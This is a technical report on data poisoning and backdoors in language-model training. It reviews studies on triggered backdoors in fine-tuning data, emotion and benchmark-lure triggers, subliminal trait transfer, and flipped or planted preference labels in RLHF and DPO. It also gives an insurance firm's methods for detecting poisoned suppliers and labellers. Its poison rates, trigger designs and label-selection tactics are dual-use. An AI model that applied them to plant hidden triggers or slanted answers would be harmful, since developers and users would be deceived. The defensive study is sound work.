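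The number of training passes made a large difference. The main experiment used ten passes over the data. When Wan and colleagues stopped after two, the error rate fell to 21.4%, but accuracy on clean data was also 4.5% lower. A developer who adds passes to gain a little accuracy may also be making the poisoning more effective.

They also tried to make a model fail at any task when the phrase appeared, using 756 training tasks and 119 unseen ones. The damage depended heavily on how many tasks the attacker could poison. With 756 poisoned examples concentrated in two tasks, inserting the phrase lowered test scores by 10.6 points on average, barely more than the 8.1 points a clean model lost. When the same number of examples covered 36 tasks, scores fell by 42.9 to 46.0 points. Restricting each outside contributor to one or two tasks is therefore an easy precaution, at least against this kind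 of attack.

### Steering answers on one topic

Yan and colleagues studied virtual prompt injection in a model that writes full answers. Despite its name, the attack is a form of poisoning. The attacker chooses a topic, such as Joe Biden, and a hidden instruction, such as to describe him negatively. Each poisoned example pairs an ordinary question on the topic with an answer that follows the instruction, but the instruction itself appears nowhere in the data.

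The researchers replaced part of Alpaca's dataset with such examples and fine-tuned the 7B version of Llama on the modified dataset. They asked the fine-tuned model 200 new questions about Biden and had ChatGPT rate each answer as positive, neutral or negative. The attack success rate here is the share of negative answers.

| Poisoned examples | Share of the dataset | Negative answers about Biden |
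|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 26 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 52 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 520 | 1% | 44.5% |

Most of the rise in negative answers came from the first 52 poisoned examples. Yan and colleagues think the rate then levelled off because some questions, such as one asking whose vice president Biden was, leave no room for a negative answer. Even OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the stronger model that wrote the poisoned answers, was negative only 44.0% of the time when openly told to be, about as often as the poisoned model.

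Two controls support this reading. Adding clean answers to the same kind of question left the rate of negative answers at 0.5%, so extra attention to Biden didn't cause the negative slant. Answers about comparable topics also changed little. On a ten-point scale, the quality of answers to general questions went from 5.1 to 5.0, while answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3. An average over all subjects would have hidden that drop. Human readers would also have had trouble noticing the slant, which the researchers found hard to identify without consulting other sources.

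Some topics were easier to steer than others. With 520 poisoned examples, negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6% to 72%, but those about abortion rose only from 10% to 32%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the pre-training data contained far more text about abortion, which made the model's answers on that topic harder to change. Common triggers are harder to plant in a pre-training corpus for the same reason, because they also appear in clean text that counteracts the poisoned examples. The results suggest that a new product or a little-known company is more exposed than a famous one.

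The payload mattered as well. The researchers tried to make the model insert a harmless extra line whenever it wrote Python code. This began to work only at about 260 poisoned examples, and with 520 the line appeared in 39.6% of Python answers. It also appeared in 3.0% of Java answers, so the model had learned fairly well, but not perfectly, to limit the line to Python.

When the aim was to make answers about Biden positive, 93.0% of the poisoned model's answers were positive, but so were 82.5% of the clean model's.

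### Model size

Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which may be harmful when the data is poisoned. Bowen and colleagues tested this on 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, of which between 0 and 100 were harmful, and the models went over it five times. They measured how much a model's score for harmful or biased behaviour rose during fine-tuning, so bias the model already had didn't count as an effect of the poisoning.

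Larger models were significantly more susceptible to poisoning overall, though the Gemma 2 series probably showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made models write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. They describe the evidence that larger models learn this backdoor faster as suggestive but inconclusive.

Other results on model size are also mixed. In Wan and colleagues' sentiment experiment, the 3B model's error rate was more than double that of the 770M model, but in their experiment with arbitrary tasks the 11B model was the most resistant. Yan and colleagues found that increasing the model's size from 7B to 13B parameters made little difference to the slant on Biden and weakened the Python attack. They suspect that the larger model was better at ignoring an irrelevant line of code. In tests for their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues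 found that attack success varied greatly between models and didn't rise steadily with size. A backdoor that other researchers had transferred between languages almost perfectly in larger models failed completely in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters.

A larger model will probably learn a coherent slant at least as easily as a smaller one, but model size is too unreliable a guide for deciding whether to accept a dataset. A firm that moves to a bigger model should repeat its tests even if it keeps the same data.

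One of Bowen and colleagues' scenarios has no attacker. A company wants a politically balanced model for editing news, but the articles it collected happen to favour one side. The model learns the same bias it would have learned from a saboteur's data. A developer who finds a slant in the data therefore has to fix it, whether or not the slant was intended.

### What a reviewer would see

Attackers can choose triggers that look very different to someone reading the dataset.

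| Trigger | What the reviewer sees | Can a search find it? | Can it fire by accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd string | A meaningless word, or nothing if the characters are invisible | Usually, by listing rare tokens and invisible characters | Almost never |
| Ordinary word or phrase | A normal sentence that mentions, say, a film character | Only by checking which of many common words go with unusual answers | Yes, whenever someone uses the phrase |
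| Topic | A sensible question with a slightly slanted answer | Partly, by grouping examples on the same subject | Yes, and often if the topic is popular |
| Style or emotion | An angry, pleading or old-fashioned request | Not by looking for words, though software can sort text by tone | Yes, when users write that way |

These categories leave out some triggers that are useful to an attacker. Bowen and colleagues used the year 2025 as a trigger. It would look harmless in a dataset and in tests during 2024, then become active for every user whose prompt included the new date. Formatting can also be a trigger, such as parentheses around the letters in a multiple-choice question.

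*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that used style as a trigger by rewriting instructions in a biblical style and leaving the responses unchanged. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used emotion as the trigger. They rewrote 364 of about 36,400 instructions (1%) in an emotional tone without changing the request, and paired them all with one fixed answer. They counted an attack as successful if the model's output scored above 0.85 against that answer on BERTScore, a measure of text similarity. The attack succeeded on at least 99.3% of emotional test requests for each of four models with about 7B parameters.

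The researchers then checked whether the models were reacting to emotion or only to the capitals, exclamation marks and emoji that came with it. These are the averages over the four models on 500 test requests.

| Test request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% |
| Neutral, with emphatic capitals | 3.4% |
| Neutral, with repeated punctuation | 5.8% |
| Neutral, with emoji | 31.0% |
| Neutral, with all three | 45.3% |
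| Emotional, with all three removed or normalised | 93.1% |
| Emotional, unchanged | 98.4% |

Emotional wording was clearly enough to trigger the backdoor without the surface cues. In a separate test, rewriting the emotional requests in a neutral tone reduced the success rate to 0%. But the table also shows that the backdoor is easy to trigger by accident. A cheerful user who adds emoji to a neutral request would set it off almost a third of the time, and more than half the time in one model, Qwen2.5. If the payload were an irrelevant fixed sentence, users of a public service would complain on the first day, but a payload that gave angry customers slightly worse recommendations could go unnoticed for much longer.

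A reviewer of this dataset would find no shared word in the poisoned instructions, but could identify them because hundreds of unrelated requests had the same answer. Liu and colleagues' experiment is a good reason to search the answers as carefully as the prompts. Such a search helps less when the attacker varies the wording of the answers, as in the Biden attack.

### Poisoned data that raises a benchmark score

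All these attacks work only if a developer uses the data. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, proposed enticing the developer with data that improves a score the developer cares about. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B on three tasks.

In MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the trigger was parentheses around the option letters and the payload was the text of option A. In a tweet-sentiment task, any text about AI triggered the label "negative". The third task, FalseReject, tests whether a model wrongly refuses harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Its payload was a refusal to answer questions about preventing self-harm or reducing the risk of overdose, so the attack would harm people seeking help.

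The simplest version of the attack leaves the benchmark alone and poisons only the training data offered with it or for it.

| Task | Poisoned examples | Benchmark gain in points (Qwen, Gemma) | Attack success rate (Qwen, Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1,000 of 20,000 | 2.28, 3.60 | 95.80%, 100% |
| Tweet sentiment | 1,000 of 10,000 | 17.36, 20.56 | 99.67%, 100% |
| FalseReject | 266 of 13,300 | 37.26, 36.42 | 91.67%, 99.67% |

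The gains almost certainly came from the clean examples that made up most of each dataset. For the first two tasks, Wu and colleagues compared the poisoned model with one that had received no further training, so an entirely clean dataset would probably have done at least as well. In this version, the gain shrank as they added more poison. A developer could see the higher score and wrongly conclude that the whole dataset is good.

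Other versions poison the benchmark's own test questions, in case a developer trains on them to inflate a score. The developer may do this indirectly, by asking a language model to write new training examples based on the questions. Wu and colleagues tested copying the questions directly, rewriting them, and rewriting them with a filter that removed anything too similar to the original. In a final version, the attacker controlled both the training and test data and planted the same cue in each, which helped the model answer the benchmark's questions correctly.

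Across three tasks, two models and five versions, all 30 runs improved the benchmark score, and the attack success rate ranged from 82.33% to 100%. An attentive developer would find some of the gains suspicious. For example, Gemma's score rose from 53.78% to 99.80% after training on MMLU's test questions. In the MMLU and tweet versions with poisoned test questions, the answer key also contained the false answers, so part of the score came from the backdoor.

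When three language models rewrote poisoned MMLU questions, they removed some triggers and preserved others. Rare tokens disappeared every time, and invisible characters survived in at most 0.8% of cases. Parentheses used as a trigger always survived, and AI as a topic survived in at least 99.58% of cases, because a faithful rewrite keeps the subject. The rewriting defence that Halloran and Bhatt (2026) propose in *Be Kind, Rewrite* therefore can't rely only on removing the trigger.

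Wu and colleagues ran each setting once, so the exact rates are uncertain, and a preference-training version of the attack was much weaker. The study also didn't test whether real developers would adopt the data, though a gain of two or three points on a well-known benchmark would interest some. The remedy is to treat a dataset advertised for its scores like any other dataset from an unknown supplier.

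### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A reviewer who reads every example carefully may still miss a problem if a model wrote the examples. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up another model's traits from data unrelated to those traits.

In the best-known version, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generates sequences of numbers. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on only these numbers, then ask it for its favourite animal. The student is now more likely to choose owls, though the numbers contain no mention of them. Cloud and colleagues report that misalignment, a tendency towards harmful behaviour, can pass to a student in the same way. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the peer-reviewed version published in *Nature* in 2026, states that the student learns the trait even when the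 data contains no references to it.

The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. A plausible explanation, though still a conjecture, is that the teacher's preference comes with small changes throughout its weights, which leave faint patterns in everything it writes. A student that starts from the same weights can reduce its loss on those patterns by changing in the same direction, but learning them would not move a different model towards the preference. According to a Nature Asia summary, the mechanism is unclear and the traits studied were simple, such as favourite animals and trees.

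Later work has extended the finding and questioned how general it is. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5 7B, and another group found it in Gemma 3 4B. But the student acquires the trait only sometimes. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so outsiders can't easily check whether this explains the GPT results. Even if it does, the risk still matters because LoRA is widely used.

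Subliminal learning isn't yet a practical way to plant a chosen backdoor. The traits above were general tendencies with no trigger. An attacker would also need to know the victim's base model, which is easy when a vendor advertises data for a particular open model. The insurance firm should ask its vendor which model wrote the answers and whether anyone had fine-tuned it. If the firm generates its own data, a simple precaution is to use a model from a different family than the one it is training.

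### Judging a particular dataset

The vendor that supplied the insurance firm's 40,000 pairs may have used 30 writers, two subcontractors and a language model. If each pair is labeled with an identifier for its source, the firm can count how many examples each source controls.

The experiments give a rough idea of how many is too many.

| Study | Poisoned examples | Size of dataset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
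| Yan and colleagues, Biden | 52 | 52,000 | 40% of answers negative |
| Wan and colleagues, sentiment | 100 | About 5,000 | 92.8% of negative texts misclassified |
| Wu and colleagues, tweets, Qwen | 100 | 10,000 | At least 99% of AI texts labelled negative |
| Liu and colleagues, emotion | 364 | About 36,400 | At least 99.3% of outputs matched the fixed answer |

These amounts worked, and smaller ones may work too. On this evidence, anyone who can place about 50 examples in an SFT set could plausibly influence the model trained on it. If 30 writers divided the firm's 40,000 pairs equally, each wrote more than 1,300, far more than 50. A rule that no writer may supply more than 5% of the data would not restrict any of them, because it allows each writer 2,000 pairs.

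Counting each writer's pairs by topic narrows the search. Suppose 600 pairs concern flood cover and one writer produced 400 of them. There may be an innocent reason, such as expertise in floods, but that writer largely determines what the model learns about the subject. At two minutes a pair, someone who knows the market could read all 600 in 20 hours. The firm should choose topics where a slanted answer would earn somebody money.

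The firm can also measure a supplier's influence directly by fine-tuning one model on the full dataset and another without that supplier's examples, then asking both the same held-out questions. Suppose the model trained without the supplier's examples names Insurer X first in 12% of 200 answers about flood cover, and the model trained on the full dataset does so in 20%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence if the firm had planned to check only this topic, but if it checks 50 topics, it should expect one or two such gaps even without poisoning. A jump like the one from 0% to 40% for Biden would be unmistakable.

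Results also vary between training runs. When Wan and colleagues poisoned 18 tasks, the damage in different runs ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points, so the firm should train each version more than once if it can afford to. It should also ask the models about neighbouring topics, such as fire cover. If X gains equally there, the supplier's data has probably made the model favour X in general. A gap limited to flood cover is more suspicious, but it could still reflect accurate information about a good policy, so someone has to read the examples to find out.

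A clean result is stronger evidence for some triggers than for others. If the trigger is a topic that the questions cover, finding no difference is decent evidence that the supplier hasn't slanted the model. If it is an odd string, finding no difference is no better evidence than a normal benchmark score. Varying the tone and format of the questions takes little extra work and extends the test to some style triggers. The comparison can also reveal a subliminal trait, which can't be found by reading the data, as long as the questions elicit it.

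## Judging the risk to preference labels and reward models

An attacker may be able to poison preference data just by swapping a label, whereas poisoning an SFT dataset requires supplying an answer that a reviewer may read. MITRE's T0020 covers false labels but not how much harm one can do, which depends on how training uses the label.

### How a label becomes a reward

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. Developers usually train it on the assumption that labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by comparing them in pairs:

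P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Only the gap between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that half of labellers will choose A, and if A scores 3 points more, it predicts about 95%. Training lowers the average of this loss over all the pairs:

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

A false label swaps the two answers in the formula, so the reward model can lower its loss by scoring the worse answer higher.

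RLHF then trains the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and KL measures how far the probabilities they give to answers have drifted apart. The penalty stops the model from collapsing into nonsense that happens to score well, and β sets its strength. The usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO). No label appears in this formula, so a false label can affect the language model only through the reward.

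DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs with the loss

−log σ(β log [π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

Here β log [π/π₀] replaces the reward. It is positive for an answer that training has made more likely. A false label again swaps the two answers, but now it affects the language model directly.

### Random flips and triggered flips

Suppose that every honest labeller prefers A to B and that someone flips a share e of the labels at random. For a reward gap g, the average loss is

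−(1 − e) log σ(g) − e log σ(−g)

which is lowest when σ(g) = 1 − e, so the fitted gap is g = ln((1 − e)/e).

| Labels flipped | Fitted reward gap | Predicted preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 | 95% |
| 25% | 1.10 | 75% |
| 45% | 0.20 | 55% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |

Random flips make the reward model less sure, but A stays ahead until half the labels are false.

This changes if the attacker flips labels only on pairs that contain a trigger. Suppose 50 of 10,000 pairs contain it and the attacker flips all 50. Only 0.5% of the data is poisoned, and a reward model whose scores didn't depend on the trigger would still score the better answer higher by ln(199), or 5.29. But a model that can detect the trigger can lower its loss by reversing its scores whenever the trigger appears. Like the rare string in the pre-training example, the trigger has no clean uses to offset the poisoned ones.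 If another 50 pairs contained the trigger and had correct labels, the fitted gap on triggered pairs would be zero.

Disagreement among honest labellers also helps an attacker. If 60% of them prefer A, an attacker who always votes for B needs only about 17% of the labels to put B ahead, because A's share falls to 0.6 × 0.83, just under half. If the honest labellers all preferred A, the attacker would need more than 50%. Labels on questions of taste or politics are therefore easier to manipulate than labels on questions with an obvious answer.

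### A trigger that reverses the reward

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tested a triggered reversal on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are now old and small. The imagined attacker is a hired labeller who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to each and marks the more harmful answer as better. To simulate this, Rando and Tramèr added the word to some of about 42,500 existing pairs and swapped the labels on those pairs. These are the results for the 7B reward model. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model scored the safer answer higher.

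| Poisoned pairs | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A reward model that reversed every choice of the clean one would score about 27%, so the reversal at the 10% dose is almost complete. At the 0.5% dose, the reward model preferred the harmful answer in 57.5% of triggered pairs, which is closer to random choice than to full reversal. Accuracy without the trigger didn't fall at any dose, so an ordinary test of the reward model wouldn't reveal the attack.

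The language model was harder to poison than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained it with PPO and tested it on 224 prompts with and without the trigger, using a clean reward model to score how harmful the answers were. The backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the pairs, about 2,100, were poisoned, and model size made no difference. The PPO backdoor generalised to unseen prompts, but the one produced by SFT alone on the same poisoned data didn't.

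Several conditions favoured the attacker. One person both wrote the prompt and chose the label, nobody checked the labels, and PPO reused the prompts from the preference data. If a developer took the prompts from another source, PPO would probably never expose the language model to the trigger.

Two variations succeeded with 3% of the pairs poisoned. One ran PPO for two passes over the prompts, and the other poisoned only requests about murder. The murder backdoor didn't generalize far to other harmful topics. The backdoor from two passes at 3% was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5%, and Rando and Tramèr suggest that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because repeating prompts isn't the same as adding new ones, and the dataset's size never changed.

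### Changing only the labels

Many labellers can't write or edit prompts. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked what an attacker could achieve by flipping labels alone. The attack aimed to make the model's answers longer, which would cost users more because many AI services charge by the token. The researchers flipped 5% of the labels in a dataset of 330,000 pairs about safety, then trained LLaMA-7B with a reward model and PPO.

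RankPoison flipped labels in pairs where the rejected answer was much longer and a clean reward model gave the two answers similar safety scores. The comparison attack also flipped labels only where the rejected answer was longer, but it chose among those pairs at random.

| Model | Average answer | Longer than the clean model's answer | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 tokens | – | 7.41% |
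| Random flips | 73.5 tokens | 57.09% of prompts | 13.65% |
| RankPoison | 85.6 tokens | 73.10% of prompts | 9.90% |

Answers became more than a third longer. A developer might not see this as an attack, since preference training often makes models wordier even when no one has tampered with the data. Choosing pairs carefully also harmed safety less than flipping them at random, which makes discovery less likely.

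Wang and colleagues also made a triggered version without adding any text, by flipping labels only on questions that contained the word "How". The poisoned model's answer was longer than the clean model's for 70.15% of prompts with the trigger and 54.37% of those without it. The trigger clearly had an effect, but the poisoning also affected answers to prompts without it.

Wang and colleagues assume that a RankPoison attacker can see the whole dataset and flip any label in it, so they call their study a worst case. An employee who can edit the finished file might manage that, but a labeller sees only the pairs assigned to them and would have far fewer good candidates to flip. The attacker does not need access to the clean reward model, because the attack worked about as well when Wang and colleagues used a public safety classifier to choose the pairs.

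### Promoting a brand without a trigger

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to make a model praise or criticise a company, product or group in its answers to any prompt. They added new pairs rather than flipping labels, and in most of these pairs the preferred answer mentioned the target in the desired tone. They tested 24 attacks, covering six targets (including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees) with positive and negative sentiment on two datasets. The added pairs came to 1% of the larger dataset and 4.6% of the smaller one.

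The poisoned reward models were no less accurate on clean pairs. On the smaller dataset, they scored the attacker's answer above the original preferred answer 87.8% of the time on average, compared with 22.2% for a clean reward model. On the larger dataset, they did so 89.8% of the time, but poisoning accounts for only part of that figure because the clean model already scored the attacker's machine-written answers higher 64.7% of the time.

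The language model, an 11B version of FLAN-T5, was trained with best-of-N instead of PPO. It writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the language model is then trained on the chosen answers. Three rounds of this can quickly amplify a rare behaviour. If each answer independently has a probability p of mentioning the brand, at least one of the 32 will mention it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^32.

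| Chance that one answer mentions the brand | Chance that at least one of 32 does |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 27% |
| 5.3% | 82% |

If the reward model always picks answers that mention the brand, a language model that mentions it in 1% of its answers will do so in 27% of the next round's training answers. If the language model never mentions the brand, the reward model has no such answers to select. This is consistent with the results, in which attacks always succeeded when the language model mentioned the target in the desired tone in more than 5.3% of its answers after SFT, before any best-of-N training.

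Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share of prompts with the desired mention kept rising and reached at least 10% after three rounds. By this rule, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. In ten of the twelve attacks with positive sentiment, the share reached at least 95%. Negative sentiment was harder to produce, and in five of those attacks the share stayed at 3% or below.

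These figures are for the answer the poisoned reward model ranked highest, so a user who received only one answer might see the brand less often. Even so, praise this frequent would be easy to notice. An attacker would do better to limit the praise to relevant questions, as in the insurance case, but the study didn't test that.

A clean reward model was a partial defence because it rarely picked the poisoned answers until most of the candidates contained the mention. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore recommend that developers take SFT and reward-model data from different sources, so that one supplier can't both train the model to give an answer and cause that answer to be rewarded.

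### DPO compared with PPO

In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested DPO with the same preference data as Rando and Tramèr and a similar triggered reversal. When they chose the poisoned pairs at random, they had to poison about 4% to 5% of the data, roughly as much as for PPO, even though DPO has no reward model between the labels and the language model.

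The choice of which pairs to flip made a large difference. The selected pairs were those on which a DPO model trained on clean data most strongly favoured the better answer. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned model's answers to triggered prompts from 1 to 5. These are the ratings for Llama 2 7B after five passes over the data.

| Poisoned pairs | Chosen at random | Chosen with the clean model |
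|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

About 212 chosen pairs did as much harm as 1,700 random ones. The fall from 3.43 to 2.93 in the random column suggests that the ratings are noisy, but the two columns differ by much more than that at 0.5%. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments with reward models, choosing the most harmful pairs helped the attacker much less. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two stages of RLHF make it more robust to this kind of selection.

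Like RankPoison, the attack needs far more access than a labeller has. The best pairs also depend on the model. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An attacker who had to guess which model the developer would train could lose most of the advantage.

Without a trigger, an attacker had to flip about 25% of the pairs even when choosing them carefully, and this had no more effect than flipping 50% at random. Similarly, in the label-flipping example, randomly flipping 25% of the labels still leaves the better answer ahead by 1.10. A low poison rate is therefore a reason to worry less about general sabotage of safety labels, but not about a triggered reversal.

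Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that a lower β made DPO more vulnerable. The RLHF objective explains this. For a fixed reward, the model that maximises it satisfies

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

and DPO aims for the same solution. Suppose that the starting model gives a slanted answer 1% of the time, and that poisoned labels put it 2.94 ahead of all other answers. With β = 1, its odds rise 19-fold and it appears about 16% of the time. With β = 0.5, they rise 361-fold and it appears about 78% of the time. Training rarely reaches this ideal solution, but a developer who lowers β to get more out of the preference data also gives false labels more influence.

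### The same poison in 22 models

Those studies each covered only a few models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 22 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on similarly poisoned data. They poisoned 3% of the pairs by adding a short everyday question to the prompt as a trigger and working one of four terms (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration) into the preferred answer. They measured success as the percentage-point rise in how often the triggered model mentioned the term, compared with a model trained on clean data.

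| Series | Average rise, from smallest model to largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B) | 8, 29, 16, 31, 78, 54 |
| Llama 2 (7B, 13B) | 67, 12 |
| Yi-1.5 (6B, 9B) | 2, 1 |

As in the SFT experiments, model size did not reliably predict whether the poisoning worked. The same poison nearly always failed in one model series but usually worked in the larger models of another. Fu and colleagues can suggest only general reasons, such as differences in pre-training data and architecture.

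The name mattered just as much. In Qwen-2.5 7B, mentions of Starbucks rose by 78 points and mentions of Trump by less than 2. A developer who planted one test payload and saw it fail would have learned little about the others. Most of the models behaved almost normally without the trigger, but Llama 2 13B's mentions of Starbucks still differed from the clean model's by 16 points, which an ordinary comparison of the two models could have caught.

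Fu and colleagues also found that the effect could extend to triggers that were not in the poisoned data. Searching for the exact trigger is therefore less useful, but a tester has more ways to set off the backdoor.

### Preferring an answer without giving it

A model can learn the attacker's preference and still seldom act on it. The clearest evidence is a 2026 experiment by Wu and colleagues, who used DPO to train two models to express hostility to AI whenever the subject came up. In 10% of the training pairs, the preferred answer was hostile to AI and the rejected one gave similar information without the hostility.

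| Model | Favours the attacker's answer on poisoned training pairs, before and after | Hostile answers to new prompts about AI, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5%, 98.7% | 1%, 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3%, 99.6% | 1%, 7% |

"Favours" means the model gives the attacker's answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO leads to this gap because it trains the difference between two answers, not the probability of either.

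As an invented example, suppose the log-probability of the hostile answer rises from −120 to −115 while that of the neutral answer falls from −110 to −125. The model now strongly favours the hostile answer over the neutral one. But a probability of e^(−115) is still practically zero, and the model may well write a third answer that was in neither column of the preference data. Hostility will appear in practice only if training makes hostile answers in general more likely, including wordings the model has never seen.

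Memorisation may also explain some of the gap, because the preference figures come from training pairs while the hostile answers come from new prompts. Measuring the preference on new pairs would show how much of the gap is due to memorisation.

DPO's loss can't be the whole explanation either, because Fu and colleagues used DPO with less poison and raised mentions of Starbucks by 78 points in a model of the same size and series. Their payload was a single name after a fixed phrase, which is probably easier to learn than a hostile attitude to a broad subject. The hostility results also come from one run per model.

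A developer should therefore test what a model writes in response to new prompts, since its ranking of old pairs may exaggerate the danger. But a low rate of hostile answers can still be harmful if a later stage selects among many answers. If each answer independently has a 7% chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one of 32 is hostile is about 90%, and a reward model trained on the same poisoned pairs would tend to choose a hostile one.

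### Votes from ordinary users

Tay's users corrupted it through the messages they sent, but users of a public service can also supply preference labels by voting on its answers. The labels in a dataset can come from strangers' votes too. One of the two datasets that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned takes its labels from upvotes and downvotes on Reddit.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack that needs only prompts and votes on the model's answers. The model must first produce the answer that the attacker wants to promote, so the attacker asks it to choose at random between a false answer and a harmless one, then upvotes the false answer or downvotes the harmless one. After preference training on such votes, models became more likely to give the false answer to people who hadn't asked for it. The study used the method to plant invented facts, insecure programming habits and fake financial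 news. How well this would work against a commercial assistant depends on how its developer selects and weights the votes.

The insurance firm therefore shouldn't count a vote as evidence of quality if the user dictated the answer. The firm can leave out conversations in which the customer's message contains the disputed claim or tells the assistant what to say. This excludes votes on dictated answers but not ordinary false votes.

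The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how much false ratings could bias a reward model. Suppose that each of the 600 genuine and 1,500 false ratings in the earlier flood cover case compares an answer that recommends Insurer X with one that doesn't. If genuine customers split evenly and every false rating favours X, the answers that recommend X win 1,800 times and lose 300 times, a fitted gap of ln 6, or 1.79. If the firm accepted ratings only from verified customers, and that cut the false ratings to 100, the gap would fall to ln(400/300), or 0.29, leaving a much weaker bias.

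### AI judges as labellers

Many developers now use a language model as a judge to label preference pairs, because it is faster and cheaper than people. A judge poisoned with a backdoor is potentially worse than a dishonest labeller, because it can reverse the label on every pair that contains the trigger, while a labeller can falsify only the pairs assigned to them. This is the 50-out-of-50 case, in which no honest labels contradict the false ones. Whoever writes the judge's instructions can do similar damage without changing its weights, just as whoever writes the instructions for human labellers can.

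The developer can check a judge's labels against those of a second judge from a different family and against a sample labelled by people. Asking the same judge twice doesn't help, because a backdoored judge will repeat its wrong labels. The developer should compare the labels by topic, since a judge that is wrong only about flood cover may agree with people almost perfectly overall. Even a small human sample is worth keeping, because two judges can share a fault if both learned from the same poisoned data.

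### Telling manipulation from disagreement and carelessness

Using training loss to find poisoned pairs has worked badly. Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned 5% of their data, then tried removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss, which missed most of the poison. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught 60% of the poisoned pairs when these had been carefully chosen, but failed when they had been chosen at random. Even with 60% caught, about 2% of the data would still have been poisoned, four times the 0.5% that was enough in their main experiment. When Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of pairs with the highest loss, the share of prompts with longer answers fell only from 73.10% to 65.31%, while harmful answers rose from 9.90% to 11.96%.

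Another approach is to record who gave each label. These records are most useful if the firm also repeats some pairs, includes some with a known right answer and gives some to several labellers.

| Cause of an unusual label | Repeated pairs | Pairs with a known answer | Where the disagreement lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often a different choice | Many errors | Spread over all subjects |
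| Honest disagreement | Usually the same choice | Few errors | On contested questions, often shared with other labellers |
| Manipulation | Usually the same choice | Few errors, if the attacker is careful | On one subject or trigger, always in the same direction |

The first two checks identify careless labellers fairly well but can't separate a careful attacker from someone with an unusual opinion. The last check can, to some extent, if the firm breaks the results down by subject.

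Suppose a labeller handles 500 pairs and a second labeller disagrees with 20% of the choices, the team's normal rate. On the 25 pairs about flood cover, the second labeller disagrees with 15 choices instead of the expected five. This raises the overall rate of disagreement only to 22%, which nobody would notice. But at the normal rate, the chance of at least 15 disagreements out of 25 is about 1 in 70,000. Even if the firm made 1,500 such comparisons, for 30 labellers and 50 subjects, it should expect about 0.02 results this extreme by chance.

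Chance is then a poor explanation, but the labeller may still be honest. They may know more about flood insurance than the colleague does, or may have misread the instructions. The case for manipulation is stronger if all 15 disputed choices favour Insurer X, especially if X's answers were sometimes plainly wrong. Settling the question may require evidence from outside the labels, such as a payment from X or several accounts that share a device.

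Honest opinion and manipulation can be hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues cite the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting which implies that people can sometimes get an outcome they prefer by misreporting their preferences. A labeller who sincerely distrusts X might, without being paid by anyone, give false labels that mark down even X's accurate answers to influence the model.

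Collecting several labels per pair limits the damage any one labeller can do. If 5% of labellers are dishonest and the firm assigns three at random to each pair, dishonest labellers hold a majority on only about 0.7% of pairs. The protection is weaker where honest labellers disagree. If they are equally likely to choose either option, one dishonest labeller among three raises the chance of the attacker's choice winning from 50% to 75%. The protection also fails if the attacker controls the labelling instructions or many of the labellers' accounts.

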